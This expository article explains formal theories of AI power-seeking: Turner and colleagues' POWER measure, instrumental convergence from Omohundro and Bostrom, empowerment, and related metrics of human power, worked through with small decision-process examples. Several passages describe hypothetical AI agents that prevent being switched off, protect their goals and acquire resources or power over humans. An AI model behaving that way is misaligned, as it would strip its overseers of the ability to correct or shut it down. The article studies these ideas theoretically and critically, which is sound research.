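# Power as the ability to achieve many different goals: formal definitions, convergently instrumental resources, and criticisms

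## Goals, means, and what it is to be useful for most goals

In one branch of the theory of artificial intelligence, power is the ability to achieve many different goals. On this view, a person in handcuffs has less power than a person at liberty because they can take up far fewer projects. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines this idea mathematically. Roughly, it measures an agent's power in a situation by how well the agent could do there, on average, across a large collection of possible goals. An agent here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, whether a person or a computer program.

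The definition grew out of a dispute about AI. Some researchers expect highly capable systems to gather resources and resist shutdown whatever task their designers set them, because resources and continued operation help with nearly any task. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, imagined a machine that tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, and turns the planet into computing hardware to do it. Other researchers answer that such stories project human ambition onto machines that have no such instincts. Turner and his co-authors wanted to know how much of the prediction follows from the structure of a situation alone, without assuming any instincts.

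### Final goals and means

A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, not as a means to something else. If someone practises scales to play a sonata well, and wants to play it well for no further reason, then playing the sonata well is a final goal and practising scales is a means.

The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and a means for another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives survival as an example in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Humans often value staying alive for its own sake, but a designer could build an artificial agent that does not value its own existence in this way. That agent would still have a reason to stay in operation if its final goal lay some way in the future, because staying in operation would let it do more to achieve that goal.

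Bostrom also argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, and his examples of possible final goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the decimals of pi. If he is right, an observer who knows only that an agent is intelligent knows almost nothing about its goals. The observer might still infer them, for example from what the designers intended, if they trust that the designers succeeded. Otherwise, Bostrom suggests looking at means, because agents with very different goals may need many of the same things to achieve them.

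### Useful for one goal, useful for most

An action or resource is instrumental when it helps achieve at least one particular goal. Buying violin strings is instrumental for someone who wants to play the violin tonight, but useless to someone who wants to go swimming. Nearly everything a person could do serves some goal, so we learn very little about an action from being told it is instrumental unless we also know the goal.

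An action or resource is convergently instrumental when it helps achieve most goals in a stated range, in a stated situation. For a person locked in a cellar, getting the door open helps with playing the violin, swimming, and most other things the person might want to do that day. Turner and colleagues define the term similarly, though informally they require only that an action help with "a range of objectives" and use the stricter word "most" in their theorems. Their example is from Atari video games, where keeping the character alive helps both a program that is trying to finish the game and one that is rewarded for satisfying its curiosity.

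The definition refers to a range of goals because some goals always fall outside it. A person whose only wish is to spend the day in the cellar, for example, gains nothing from an open door. The definition also refers to the situation because a means can lose its use when circumstances change. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. Its capacity to process information was worth maintaining during the search but not afterwards. He makes the same point about intelligence more generally, since an agent with reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own.

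### Omohundro and Bostrom

The claim that very different goals call for similar means entered AI research in its present form with *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), a paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro that appeared in a conference volume in February 2008. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These included tendencies to improve themselves, to protect themselves and their goals from interference, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently.

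Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute presentation from March 2008, illustrated the argument with a chess-playing robot. He defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, and he deliberately left open what the goal is and how the system is built. The robot can't play chess if somebody turns it off, so being off rates very low by its own standard and it will act to prevent that. It will also try to get more space, time, free energy and matter, because these would let it pursue chess more effectively. The same reasoning applies to almost any other goal.

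Omohundro was careful to say "almost". He acknowledged, for example, that a system will sometimes do better by changing its goals than by protecting them. In a conflict, an agent that visibly rewrites itself to value retaliation, even when retaliating would harm it, makes its threats believable and may never have to carry them out.

Bostrom kept the underlying idea but dropped the word "drive", which he thought suggested an inner urge that people feel and sometimes resist. His counterexample was filing a tax return. This is a fairly convergent means for people in present-day societies, because it averts trouble that would interfere with many other aims, but nobody would say that people have a drive to do it.

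In his own statement, the instrumental convergence thesis, he claims that there are several things whose attainment "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across a wide range of final goals and situations. He infers that these things are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". The candidates he discusses are survival, the preservation of one's final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

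The first part is about what would help agents, and the second is about what they will do. Bostrom connects them through intelligence: the better an agent is at reasoning from ends to means, the more likely it is to notice a useful means and take it. But he does not claim that every agent will always seek more resources. An agent without efficient technology may use up more resources than it gains by gathering them, and one that arrives after its competitors have divided up the available resources may find none left. He adds that a clever agent might pursue a predictable aim by methods nobody foresaw. Critics have since challenged the step from usefulness to pursuit itself. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) treats the two parts as separate claims, with the claim about pursuit much harder to establish.

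The terminology has changed slightly since Bostrom wrote. Turner's early work described actions as "instrumentally convergent", until his co-author Andrew Critch asked what was converging. The theory contains no process that approaches a limit; a plan is either optimal for a given goal or it is not. Turner then tried "robustly instrumental", to convey that an action stays useful when one goal replaces another. He knew that many readers were used to the older phrase, and by 2022 he had dropped the new one. He still prefers "convergently instrumental" to "instrumentally convergent" because it is more precise. In the preferred phrase, "instrumental" means that the action is a means, and "convergently" adds that it is a means to many ends.

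### Power to and power over

Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that Omohundro and Bostrom made little use of the word "power". Later writers introduced it. The word seems to cover most of the list, since resources, information and better reasoning all make an agent more able to reach its goals, and an agent that no longer exists cannot reach any.

The word "power" has at least two senses, however. *Power to* is the ability to bring something about if one chooses. *Power over* is a relation between parties, such as a prison guard's control of the prisoners. A hiker alone in the mountains with a good map and a week's food has the power to reach a dozen valleys but has power over nobody. The two often go together. For example, a general who commands an army can do things that a private citizen cannot. But a guard who must follow orders every minute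 of the day has power over the prisoners and little power to pursue his own aims.

Turner and colleagues start from "power to". They cite the philosopher Sattarov, whose 2019 book on power and technology sets out what he calls the dispositional view, on which power is a capacity or potential to bring about outcomes. Sattarov has social, political and moral outcomes in mind, but Turner and colleagues drop that restriction and speak of the ability to achieve a range of goals, so reaching a valley counts as much as winning an election. In a short talk under his online name, TurnTrout, Turner contrasted this with an older approach, on which power depends on whether an agent's actions are necessary or sufficient to cause a wider range of outcomes. He thinks it better to ask how well the agent could do, on average, at many different goals.

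The worry that prompted this work is mostly about power over others. Turner and colleagues begin by writing that power-seeking agents "might gain power over humans", and Thorstad examines an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that includes the premise that some AI systems will seek power over humans "in high-impact ways". The formal definition does not mention other people, so it is unclear how well it fits this worry.

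### A small environment

Turner and colleagues state their theory for Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP has states, each a complete description of how things stand at a moment, and actions that lead from one state to the next. The chance of reaching a particular next state, called a transition probability, depends only on the current state and the action taken.

Turner explains the theory with an MDP of five states. In the start state, the agent can take a piece of candy or wait. If it takes the candy, it has candy from then on. If it waits, it then chooses between a bar of chocolate and hugging a friend, and that choice is also permanent.

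| State | What the agent can do there |
|---|---|
| Start | Go to candy, or go to wait |
| Wait | Go to chocolate, or go to hug |
| Candy | Stay |
| Chocolate | Stay |
| Hug | Stay |

Candy, chocolate and hug are terminal states, which the agent can never leave. In other models, a terminal state often represents shutdown or death. "Wait" is a separate state where the agent spends one time step, and it cannot go back to the start from there. Every action in this example has only one possible result, so all the transition probabilities are 0 or 1, although the theory also covers environments that involve chance.

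So far the model contains no goal. A reward function supplies one by giving each state a number. One reward function might give hug a 1 and every other state a 0, representing an agent that cares only about hugging. Another might give candy a high number, chocolate a slightly lower one, and wait a small negative one, representing an agent that likes sweets and dislikes waiting. Because the reward function can vary while the layout of the environment stays the same, Turner and colleagues can ask the same question about one situation for a great many goals.

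A policy is a rule that specifies which action the agent takes in each state. "Wait at the start, then choose the hug" is a policy. "Take the candy at the start, and choose the hug if ever at wait" is also a policy, even though an agent that follows it never reaches wait. A policy is optimal for a reward function if no other policy earns more reward.

Which path gives an agent more reward depends on how the agent weighs the present against the future. The discount rate γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1, sets how much the next step's reward counts relative to this step's. If γ is one half, reward one step away counts half as much as reward now, and reward two steps away counts a quarter as much. If γ is close to 0, an agent at the start is in effect comparing candy with wait, because those are the only places it can be one step later. If γ is close to 1, the single step spent at wait hardly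 matters beside the long future that follows it, so the agent is comparing ending up with candy, chocolate or a hug.

Optimal value puts these pieces together. It is the most discounted reward an agent can expect from a given state under a given reward function. In symbols, for a reward function R and a state s, it is the largest expected value of

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + γ³R(s₃) + …

that any policy achieves, where s₀ is s itself and s₁, s₂ and so on are the states the agent passes through afterwards. The sum has no last term, because an agent in a terminal state goes on collecting that state's reward at every step, but as long as γ is below 1 the later terms shrink fast enough to keep the total finite.

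Optimal value is defined for a single reward function. In the wait state, an agent that cares only about hugs has a high optimal value, while an agent that cares only about candy has an optimal value of zero because it can no longer reach the candy. To measure power, Turner and colleagues average optimal value over many reward functions and then make two adjustments. They call the result POWER.

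## How Turner and colleagues define power

### Averaging over goals

Averaging over goals requires a rule for how much each goal counts. Turner and colleagues use a probability distribution over reward functions, written D, which can make some more likely than others. The simplest distribution draws each state's reward independently from the range 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Most of the examples below use this uniform distribution.

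The agent itself knows its reward function R, so from its current state s it obtains the optimal value V*(s, γ). E[V*(s, γ)] is the average of these optimal values over all reward functions D can produce, weighted by probability. Turner and colleagues require rewards to stay within fixed limits, which keeps the average finite.

Options have value in this theory because the agent learns its goal before choosing its policy, so it can fit its choice to its goal. If it had to commit to a policy before learning its goal, a position with many options would be no better than a position with none. Under the uniform distribution every state is worth 1/2 on average, so every policy would do equally well.

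### Two problems with the plain average

Average optimal value on its own is a poor measure of power. At candy, the agent has no choices left and collects the same reward forever. That reward is 1/2 on average, so average optimal value there is 1/2 + γ/2 + γ²/2 + …, or 1/(2(1 − γ)). This is 5 when γ is 0.9 and 50 when γ is 0.99, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The agent is equally stuck in every case, and the value grows only because a higher γ gives later rewards more weight.

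The plain average also includes the reward of the agent's current state, which the agent cannot change. Suppose D gives wait a reward of 1,000 and every other state a random reward from 0 to 1. The average optimal value at wait would then exceed 1,000, even though the agent collects the 1,000 once whatever it does and can only choose between chocolate and a hug.

Turner and colleagues repair both problems in one formula:

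POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state, γ is a discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, and E again averages over D. Subtracting R(s), the reward for the current state, leaves γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + γ³R(s₃) + …. The weights γ, γ², γ³, … add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes them add up to 1 and turns the sum into a weighted average of future rewards. The next step gets weight 1 − γ, the step after it gets γ(1 − γ), and so on.

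POWER is the average reward per step that an optimal agent collects from the next step onwards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, POWER does too, however patient the agent is. The formula subtracts R(s) only once, so if the agent stays in s or returns to it, the rewards it gets there later still count.

### POWER in the candy environment

The highest of n numbers drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 is n/(n + 1) on average. The numbers divide the interval into n + 1 gaps with the same average length, 1/(n + 1), and the highest number is one gap below 1. The highest of two numbers is therefore 2/3 on average, and the highest of three is 3/4.

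| State | POWER under the uniform distribution |
|---|---|
| Candy, chocolate or hug | 1/2 |
| Wait | 2/3 |
| Start | 2/3 + γ²/12 |

At candy, the agent receives R(candy) at every future step, so POWER is the average of a single random number. At wait, the agent goes to whichever of chocolate and hug has the higher reward and stays there, so POWER is the average of the higher of two numbers. Neither result depends on γ.

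At the start, the agent compares R(candy) with (1 − γ)R(wait) + γM, where M is the higher of the rewards for chocolate and hug. When γ is close to 0, the agent gets roughly the higher of the rewards for candy and wait, so POWER is close to 2/3. When γ is close to 1, it gets roughly the highest of the rewards for candy, chocolate and hug, so POWER is close to 3/4. For any γ between 0 and 1, POWER is 2/3 + γ²/12, which is 11/16 when γ is one half.

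More patience does not always mean more POWER. Suppose a swimmer can float at the surface for as long as she likes but must come up one step after every dive. For a state with this structure, Turner and colleagues calculate a POWER of (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from 2/3 to 7/12 as the discount factor γ rises from 0 to 1. With a very short horizon, the swimmer cares only about the next step, so she can choose whichever position has the higher reward. A patient swimmer also cares about later steps, and if she prefers diving, she can dive only every other step.

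Which of two positions has more POWER can depend on the discount rate γ. Suppose a day-tripper can choose among three museums this afternoon, but must then take a coach to a particular town and stay there permanently. An emigrant is on a train to a junction, where she will choose one of three towns to settle in. If we treat each stage as one step, the day-tripper's POWER is 3/4 − γ/4 and the emigrant's is 1/2 + γ/4. The day-tripper therefore has more POWER when γ is below one half and less when it is above.

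### Limits on how POWER varies

POWER is at most the average, over D, of the highest reward in the environment. An agent reaches this limit if it can move to any state in one step with certainty and stay there. In the candy environment, the limit is 5/6, the average highest reward among five states. POWER at the start state is below this limit even for a very patient agent, because the agent cannot stay in start or wait when one of those states has the highest reward.

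POWER also changes continuously with the discount rate γ. The formula is undefined at γ = 0 and γ = 1, but POWER approaches a definite value at each end, and Turner and colleagues prove a fixed bound on how fast it changes in between. They use this to extend results from γ = 1, where only the agent's long-run situation counts and many questions are easier to answer. If one state has strictly more POWER than another at γ = 1, it also has more at every γ close enough to 1.

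When γ is close to 1, two states have nearly the same POWER if an agent can move from either one to the other in one step with certainty. The difference is at most (c − b)(1 − γ), where b and c are the lowest and highest possible rewards. An agent in either state can cross over and then do whatever it would have done in the other, so starting in the wrong state delays it by only one step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, POWER in two rooms joined by an unlocked door differs by at most 0.01. In a row of ten such rooms, the first and the last differ by at most 0.09. When γ is close to 1, an agent's POWER therefore changes little with each move it can reverse in one step, but it can fall sharply after a move the agent can't undo.

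### Seeking power

Turner and colleagues define power-seeking as a comparison between two actions in the same state. Action a seeks more POWER than action a′ if the expected POWER of the state that follows a is at least as high as the expected POWER of the state that follows a′. At the start of the candy environment, waiting leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3 and taking the candy leads to one with a POWER of 1/2, so waiting seeks more POWER. A button that sent the agent to either state with equal probability would have an expected POWER of 7/12.

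The definition uses the phrase "at least as high", so two actions that lead to equally powerful states each seek more POWER than the other, as chocolate and hug do at wait. To say that one action does better, one must specify that it seeks strictly more POWER.

An agent can seek POWER and end up with less than it had, because seeking POWER is defined by comparing actions. When γ is close to 1, the agent has a POWER of 3/4 at the start and 2/3 after waiting. Waiting still seeks POWER compared with taking the candy, which would have left the agent with 1/2. In every environment, the formula implies that the POWER of a state is at least (1 − γ) times the average reward at the next state plus γ times the expected POWER there, whichever action the agent takes. The reward term vanishes as γ approaches 1, so a perfectly patient agent can never expect to increase its POWER by acting, although it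 may do so by luck. The POWER of its present state already includes everything it could reach from there, so it seeks POWER by choosing actions that it expects to lose less POWER than the alternatives.

We would usually say that a student gains power by qualifying as a doctor, but for a perfectly patient agent the formal measure already includes the possibility of qualifying. With a lower discount rate, the measure is closer to the everyday idea, because distant options add little to POWER until the agent gets near them. When γ is one half, the emigrant's POWER is 5/8 on the train, 3/4 at the junction, and 1/2 once she has settled in a town.

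An optimal policy need not take the most power-seeking action at every step. The emigrant gains POWER in order to use it. If she were allowed to live at the junction, staying there would seek strictly more POWER than moving to any of the three towns, because all three would remain within reach. But if she stayed forever, she would never live in a town, which is optimal only if her reward function ranks the junction above all three.

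### How POWER depends on the distribution

These numbers depend on D. Suppose candy represents shutdown, and D gives shutdown a reward of 1 and every other state 0. The POWER of shutdown is then 1, the maximum, and the POWER of wait is 0. Turner and colleagues give a similar example, in which their formula assigns the greatest power to a state where the agent can do nothing, because every goal in D calls for doing nothing.

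The choice of D affects POWER even when D treats all states alike. Suppose each state independently has a reward of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. POWER is then p at candy and 1 − (1 − p)² at wait. When p is 0.01, these are 0.01 and 0.0199, so the second option almost doubles the agent's POWER. When p is 0.99, they are 0.99 and 0.9999, so the second option raises it by only 1%. The proportional gain from an extra option is therefore larger when goals are harder to satisfy.

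A single value of POWER is also hard to interpret. Adding 10 to every reward adds 10 to the POWER of every state without changing what the agent can do. POWER is useful for comparing states or actions under the same reward distribution.

In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Turner said that power measured with some uniform distribution over goals should correlate "pretty well" with real-world power. He was talking about limited environments, where the worry is that an agent will break things rather than take over the world. For their general results, Turner and colleagues do not rely on any one distribution. They ask how often one state has more POWER than another when they reshuffle the rewards among the states.

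### Empowerment

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv had already proposed a measure of an agent's control over its surroundings, called empowerment. They described it as "how much control or influence" an agent has, as quoted in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025). Empowerment makes no reference to goals. It measures how much information about the agent's actions its later observations can carry.

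Empowerment is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The mutual information between two quantities is the average number of bits that knowing one reveals about the other. An agent's empowerment over n steps is the highest mutual information that any way of choosing actions can produce between its next n actions and the observation that follows them. Information theorists call this the capacity of the channel from actions to observations.

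When chance plays no part, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about in n steps. If the agent observes its state, empowerment at the start of the candy environment is 1 bit over one step, because the agent can reach candy or wait. Over two steps, empowerment is about 1.58 bits, because the agent can reach candy, chocolate or hug. At candy, empowerment is 0 bits but POWER is 1/2, so only empowerment has a zero that means the agent has no control.

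Turner and colleagues object that someone has to choose the number of steps n, which is unrelated to how much the agent cares about the future. They also give environments in which empowerment seems to go wrong. In one, empowerment depends on whether n is even, so it never converges as n grows. A corridor with three side rooms has this property if the agent must move at every step and each room leads only back to the corridor. After an odd number of steps, an agent that started in the corridor can be in any of the three rooms, so its empowerment is 1.58 bits. After an even number, it is always back in the corridor, so its empowerment is 0. The corridor's POWER does converge, to 5/8 under the uniform distribution, as γ approaches 1.

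Their other example compares two environments with the same empowerment at every n, but the agent has more control in one of them. The environments are like two restaurants. One offers two set menus, soup followed by cake or salad followed by fruit, and the other lets the diner choose each course separately. In both, the diner can be eating either of two things after one step and either of two things after two steps, so empowerment is 1 bit each time. But only the second restaurant lets the diner have soup and then fruit. With γ at one half and uniform rewards, POWER is about 0.67 in the second restaurant and 0.62 in the first.

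Turner and colleagues accept that a change to empowerment could deal with these cases, perhaps by measuring the information that actions carry into the whole sequence of states, not just the last one. The set menus allow two sequences and the free choice allows four, so the revised measure would be 1 bit and 2 bits respectively. In the corridor it would grow steadily with the number of steps, and dividing by that number would give a stable rate. They still think POWER suits Markov decision processes better, because it is built from optimal value. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner says only that POWER "seems better". The counterexamples are good evidence against measuring control by final states alone, but they don't show that a measure of control has to involve goals.

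### Control that is no use for any goal

A later paper gives a stronger reason to bring in goals. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, already use the revised kind of empowerment, which covers whole sequences of states and lets the agent react to what it sees on the way. They describe a person with four possible goals and three time steps, whose controls work only if a robot lets them. In one arrangement, the robot blocks every action that would achieve a goal but leaves the person a board of seven switches. The person can flip one switch or leave the board alone, which gives eight choices at each of the three steps, or 9 bits of empowerment. In the other arrangement, the switches are dead but the person can achieve any of the four goals for certain. Only thirteen different sequences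 are possible, so empowerment is about 3.7 bits. A robot instructed to maximise the person's empowerment would therefore choose the first arrangement, in which the person can't achieve any goal.

POWER has the same weakness if D assigns reward to every pattern of switches. It avoids the problem if D assigns reward only to states that matter for the four goals, but then someone must know which states those are. Empowerment can involve a similar choice. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a "sensor", a mathematical filter that picks out the parts of the future state an agent seeks to control, and measures empowerment only over those parts. Both approaches therefore need some information about what is worth controlling to produce a useful measure.

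Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also prove that a person who can reliably achieve many different goals must have at least a certain amount of empowerment, but that a person with a great deal of empowerment may be unable to achieve any. They then ranked the states in 1,000 random environments of 50 states each, once by empowerment and once by a score that rises with goal achievement. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The two measures ranked states differently quite often, even though the environments favoured agreement because every possible outcome was somebody's potential goal.

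*Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) distinguishes control over observations from control over the state of the world. An agent that can write directly to its own sensors can produce any reading it likes without changing anything else, so this control is of little use. *Active Inference* (2026) separates the control an agent could have in principle from the control it believes it has. POWER measures the former, since it assumes that the agent finds the best policy, though Turner and colleagues also give a version for imperfect agents.

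### Counting the goals a person can reach

Real people's limits are central to the measure that Heitzig and Potham (2025) designed for AI systems meant to preserve human power, in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. They still average over goals, but their goals are events that either happen or do not, instead of reward functions. For each goal, they estimate how likely a person would be to achieve it, using a model of how people actually behave, including their habits, mistakes and expectations about others. They also assume that the person guards against the worst action the AI system has not ruled out. The system can therefore increase a person's power by committing to something, such as labelling its buttons properly, without guessing what the person wants.

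Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive most of the formula from a list of axioms. One axiom says that adding an unreachable goal leaves power unchanged. Another says that power in two unconnected situations adds up. The result for a person h in state s is

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

where the sum runs over the possible goals g, C(s, g) is the probability of achieving g, discounted for delay, and ζ (zeta) is a number above 1. Someone who can choose among k goals, and achieve any of them with certainty and without delay, has log₂ k bits of power. Raising the probabilities to a power above 1 makes reliable options count for more than gambles, and Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2.

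A choice between two coin tosses shows how the measures differ. Each toss has two possible results, and all four results are different.

| Situation | POWER, uniform rewards | Empowerment over one step | Heitzig and Potham's measure, ζ = 2, no discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One certain outcome | 1/2 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Choice of two certain outcomes | 2/3 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Choice of two coin tosses | about 0.62 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
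| Choice of three certain outcomes | 3/4 | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |

Empowerment is the same for a choice between two coin tosses as for a choice between two certain outcomes, because the result shows which toss the person chose. POWER is lower for the tosses, since an agent that wants one of the four results can get it only half the time. Heitzig and Potham's measure falls the most, and with ζ = 2 it is no higher for a choice between two gambles than for no choice. That penalty seems too large, because a person who wants heads and not tails has lost something if somebody else picks the coin, but its size depends on ζ, and the axioms require only that ζ is above 1.

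### Power without a distribution

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, starts from the set of futures that an agent can bring about and rejects averaging over goals. He studies a person who relies more and more on an AI adviser. Because that person has one set of goals, Oberman sees no reason to measure their power with a distribution over many. He counts one position as at least as powerful as another if it offers every future that the other does or, equivalently, if its optimal value is at least as high for every possible goal. POWER is then one of several ways to turn the set of futures into a single number.

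Nobody can dispute this ordering by proposing a different distribution, but it leaves many pairs unranked. Oberman gives the example of a rich person who cannot leave the house and a poor person who can go anywhere, each of whom can do things the other cannot. In a Markov decision process, the ordering cannot rank any two different states, because the goal of being in a given state now and for as long as possible favours that state over any other, so even wait does not rank above candy. The ordering is more useful for comparing the same state under different conditions, as Oberman does to show that, under certain assumptions, a person's power falls or stays the same as the adviser's influence over their behaviour grows.

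He also objects that POWER measures luck along with control. He argues that a good measure should track whether an agent can change outcomes, not how valuable its reachable outcomes already happen to be. The example in which shutdown has all the reward supports him, since POWER there is 1 even though the agent controls nothing. But the objection is weaker under the uniform distribution. There, an agent with no choices has a POWER of 1/2 in every state, so luck adds the same amount everywhere, and any difference in POWER between two states comes from what the agent can do in them.

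## When an action is optimal for most reward functions

POWER measures how well an agent could do from a given position, on average over many goals, but it does not directly determine which action an agent with one of those goals would take. Turner and colleagues therefore define optimality probability, written P_D(s, a, γ), as the probability that a reward function drawn from a distribution D has at least one optimal policy that takes action a in state s at discount rate γ.

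Optimality probability is their formal counterpart to "convergently instrumental". Taking the train to the city is convergently instrumental compared with staying at home if it is part of the best plan for more goals than staying at home is. The formal version is stricter than the informal one, because an action counts only for the goals it serves best. A slow bus to the city helps with every errand there, but if a faster train leaves at the same time and costs the same, the bus may be optimal for none of them. The formal version also counts an action that is slightly better than the alternative as much as one that is far better.

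If two actions tie, both are optimal, so optimality probabilities can add up to more than 1. For an agent that values all states equally, every action has an optimality probability of 1.

### Candy or wait

As in the calculation of POWER, the agent at the start compares R(candy) with X = (1 − γ)R(wait) + γM, where M is the higher of the rewards for chocolate and hug. Under the uniform distribution, both sides of the comparison lie between 0 and 1. The chance that a uniform random number falls below x is x itself, so for any given X, waiting is better with probability X. The overall probability that waiting is optimal is therefore the average of X. Since R(wait) is 1/2 on average and M is 2/3 on average,

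P_D(start, wait, γ) = (1 − γ)/2 + 2γ/3 = 1/2 + γ/6.

When γ is near 0, waiting is optimal for half of the reward functions. When γ is near 1, it is optimal for two thirds of them, because only the three final states matter, each is equally likely to have the highest reward, and two of them can be reached by waiting.

The figure of 2/3 holds for any continuous distribution, not just the uniform one, as long as each state's reward is drawn independently from that same distribution, because no final state then has an advantage over the others. At intermediate values of γ, however, the shape of the distribution matters.

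### From one distribution to orbits

If every reward function in D rewards only candy, taking the candy is always optimal, so a sceptic could object that an action's optimality probability reflects the choice of D. Early versions of the theorems met this objection by assuming that each state's reward is drawn independently from one distribution, but few realistic goals fit this assumption. For example, someone who wants a tidy office will give similar rewards to all the states in which the office is tidy.

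Turner and colleagues dropped the assumption and instead compared reshuffled versions of the same reward function. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions made by reshuffling which states get which rewards. If the five states of the candy environment all have different rewards, the orbit has 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 members. If one state has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, the orbit has only five members, one for each state that could have the 1.

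Suppose the agent wants the highest average reward per step over an unlimited future. A single step spent at start or wait then does not affect the average, and the five members of the smaller orbit compare as follows.

| State with the reward of 1 | Optimal action at the start |
|---|---|
| Start | Either |
| Wait | Either |
| Candy | Take the candy |
| Chocolate | Wait |
| Hug | Wait |

Waiting is strictly better in two cases and taking the candy in one. An agent with a discount rate strictly between 0 and 1 would also prefer to wait when the reward is in the wait state, since it would collect that reward once, making the count three to one. In the larger orbit, where all five rewards differ, the agent maximising average reward should wait in 80 cases and take the candy in 40.

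Distributions over reward functions have orbits too. Reshuffling a distribution means reshuffling every reward function it might produce in the same way. Turner and colleagues say that an inequality holds "for most" distributions, and write

P_D(s, a, γ) ≥_most P_D(s, a′, γ),

when the following is true for every distribution D: among the members of D's orbit, at least as many give action a the higher optimality probability as give it to a′.

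This relation must hold in the orbit of every distribution, including one that produces a single reward function with certainty, so it applies even when we know exactly which reward function the agent has. But "at least as many" includes an even split, and ties are not counted, so "for most" guarantees only that a does at least as well as a′ in at least half of each orbit. For example, two actions with identical effects each satisfy the relation against the other.

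To show that a has a real advantage, Turner and colleagues also prove that the reverse relation fails, which means that a wins a strict majority in at least one orbit. It cannot win one in every orbit, because a reward function that gives all states the same reward is the only member of its orbit, and all actions tie under it.

The older results follow as the special case in which each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. Permuting the states then leaves the distribution over reward functions unchanged, so its orbit has a single member and the "for most" claim reduces to an inequality between two probabilities.

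Most reshufflings can give shutdown less POWER than a second state, and most can give the second state less POWER than a third, even if fewer than half put all three states in that order. This is possible because, as Turner and colleagues point out, the two majorities need not contain the same reshufflings. Counting reshufflings also gives each one the same weight, although a designer may be far more likely to choose some than others, so the count may not predict what a real agent will do.

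### Options that contain a relabelled copy

Optimality probability looks hard to calculate in a large environment, where finding the best policy for even one reward function may take a lot of work. Turner and colleagues avoid the calculation by comparing the sets of options that two actions make available.

They describe an option by its visit distribution, which records how often the agent expects to be in each state, with later visits discounted. In the candy environment, the agent has three options at the start:

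| Option | Start | Wait | Candy | Chocolate | Hug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the candy | 1 | 0 | γ/(1 − γ) | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, then chocolate | 1 | γ | 0 | γ²/(1 − γ) | 0 |
| Wait, then hug | 1 | γ | 0 | 0 | γ²/(1 − γ) |

An option's value is the sum of the numbers in its row, each multiplied by the reward for the corresponding state. The optimal value is the highest value of any option.

Write F(a) for the set of visit distributions available to an agent that takes action a in state s. F(a) contains a copy of F(a′) if we can swap some pairs of states, leaving the rest alone, so that every visit distribution in F(a′) turns into one in F(a). If φ is the swap, the condition is φ·F(a′) ⊆ F(a). Turner and colleagues prove that when it holds,

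P_D(s, a, γ) ≥_most P_D(s, a′, γ) for every γ from 0 to 1.

They also require that the agent can reach the states beyond a and a′ from s only by taking a, a′, or an action with exactly the same effect as one of them. If a third action led to some of the same states, the swap would also change that action's value. The same relabelling shows that a tends to seek more POWER than a′, as long as a′ does not lead back to s.

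The result covers a slightly altered version of the candy environment, in which the agent has to spend one step in a shop before it can take the candy and keep it. Swapping shop with wait, and candy with chocolate, turns "shop, then candy" into "wait, then chocolate", which is one of the options available after waiting. The agent can also choose the hug after waiting. Waiting therefore tends to be optimal over going to the shop at every discount rate.

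The proof uses the same swap of rewards. If the shop is strictly better under some reward function, then shop and candy together must be worth more than wait and chocolate together. After the swap, wait and chocolate have the rewards that shop and candy had, and vice versa, so waiting is now strictly better. Performing the swap twice restores the original reward function, so two different reward functions can never turn into the same one. Each reshuffling in which the shop is better therefore has its own partner in which waiting is better, so waiting is better in at least as many reshufflings as the shop is. The hug can only add to the advantage of waiting, because it gives the agent another way to do well there.

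The argument fails in the original environment because an agent that takes the candy visits two states, while an agent that waits visits three. Swapping labels only moves the numbers in a row of the table between columns, so it cannot turn two non-zero numbers into three. An agent that waits can reach more final states, but none of its options is a relabelled copy of going straight to the candy.

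The missing step matters in some cases. Suppose the states carry penalties instead of benefits, the five penalties are 1, 100, 10,000, 1 million and 100 million in some order, and γ is one half. An agent that takes the candy incurs candy's penalty at every future step. An agent that waits incurs, on a weighted average, half the penalty of wait plus half the penalty of chocolate or hug, whichever is smaller. The penalties are so far apart that the comparison depends only on the largest one on each path. Waiting is therefore better only if candy's penalty is larger than wait's and also larger than the smaller of chocolate's and hug's. Waiting is better in 50 of the 120 reshufflings, and taking the candy is better in the other 70.

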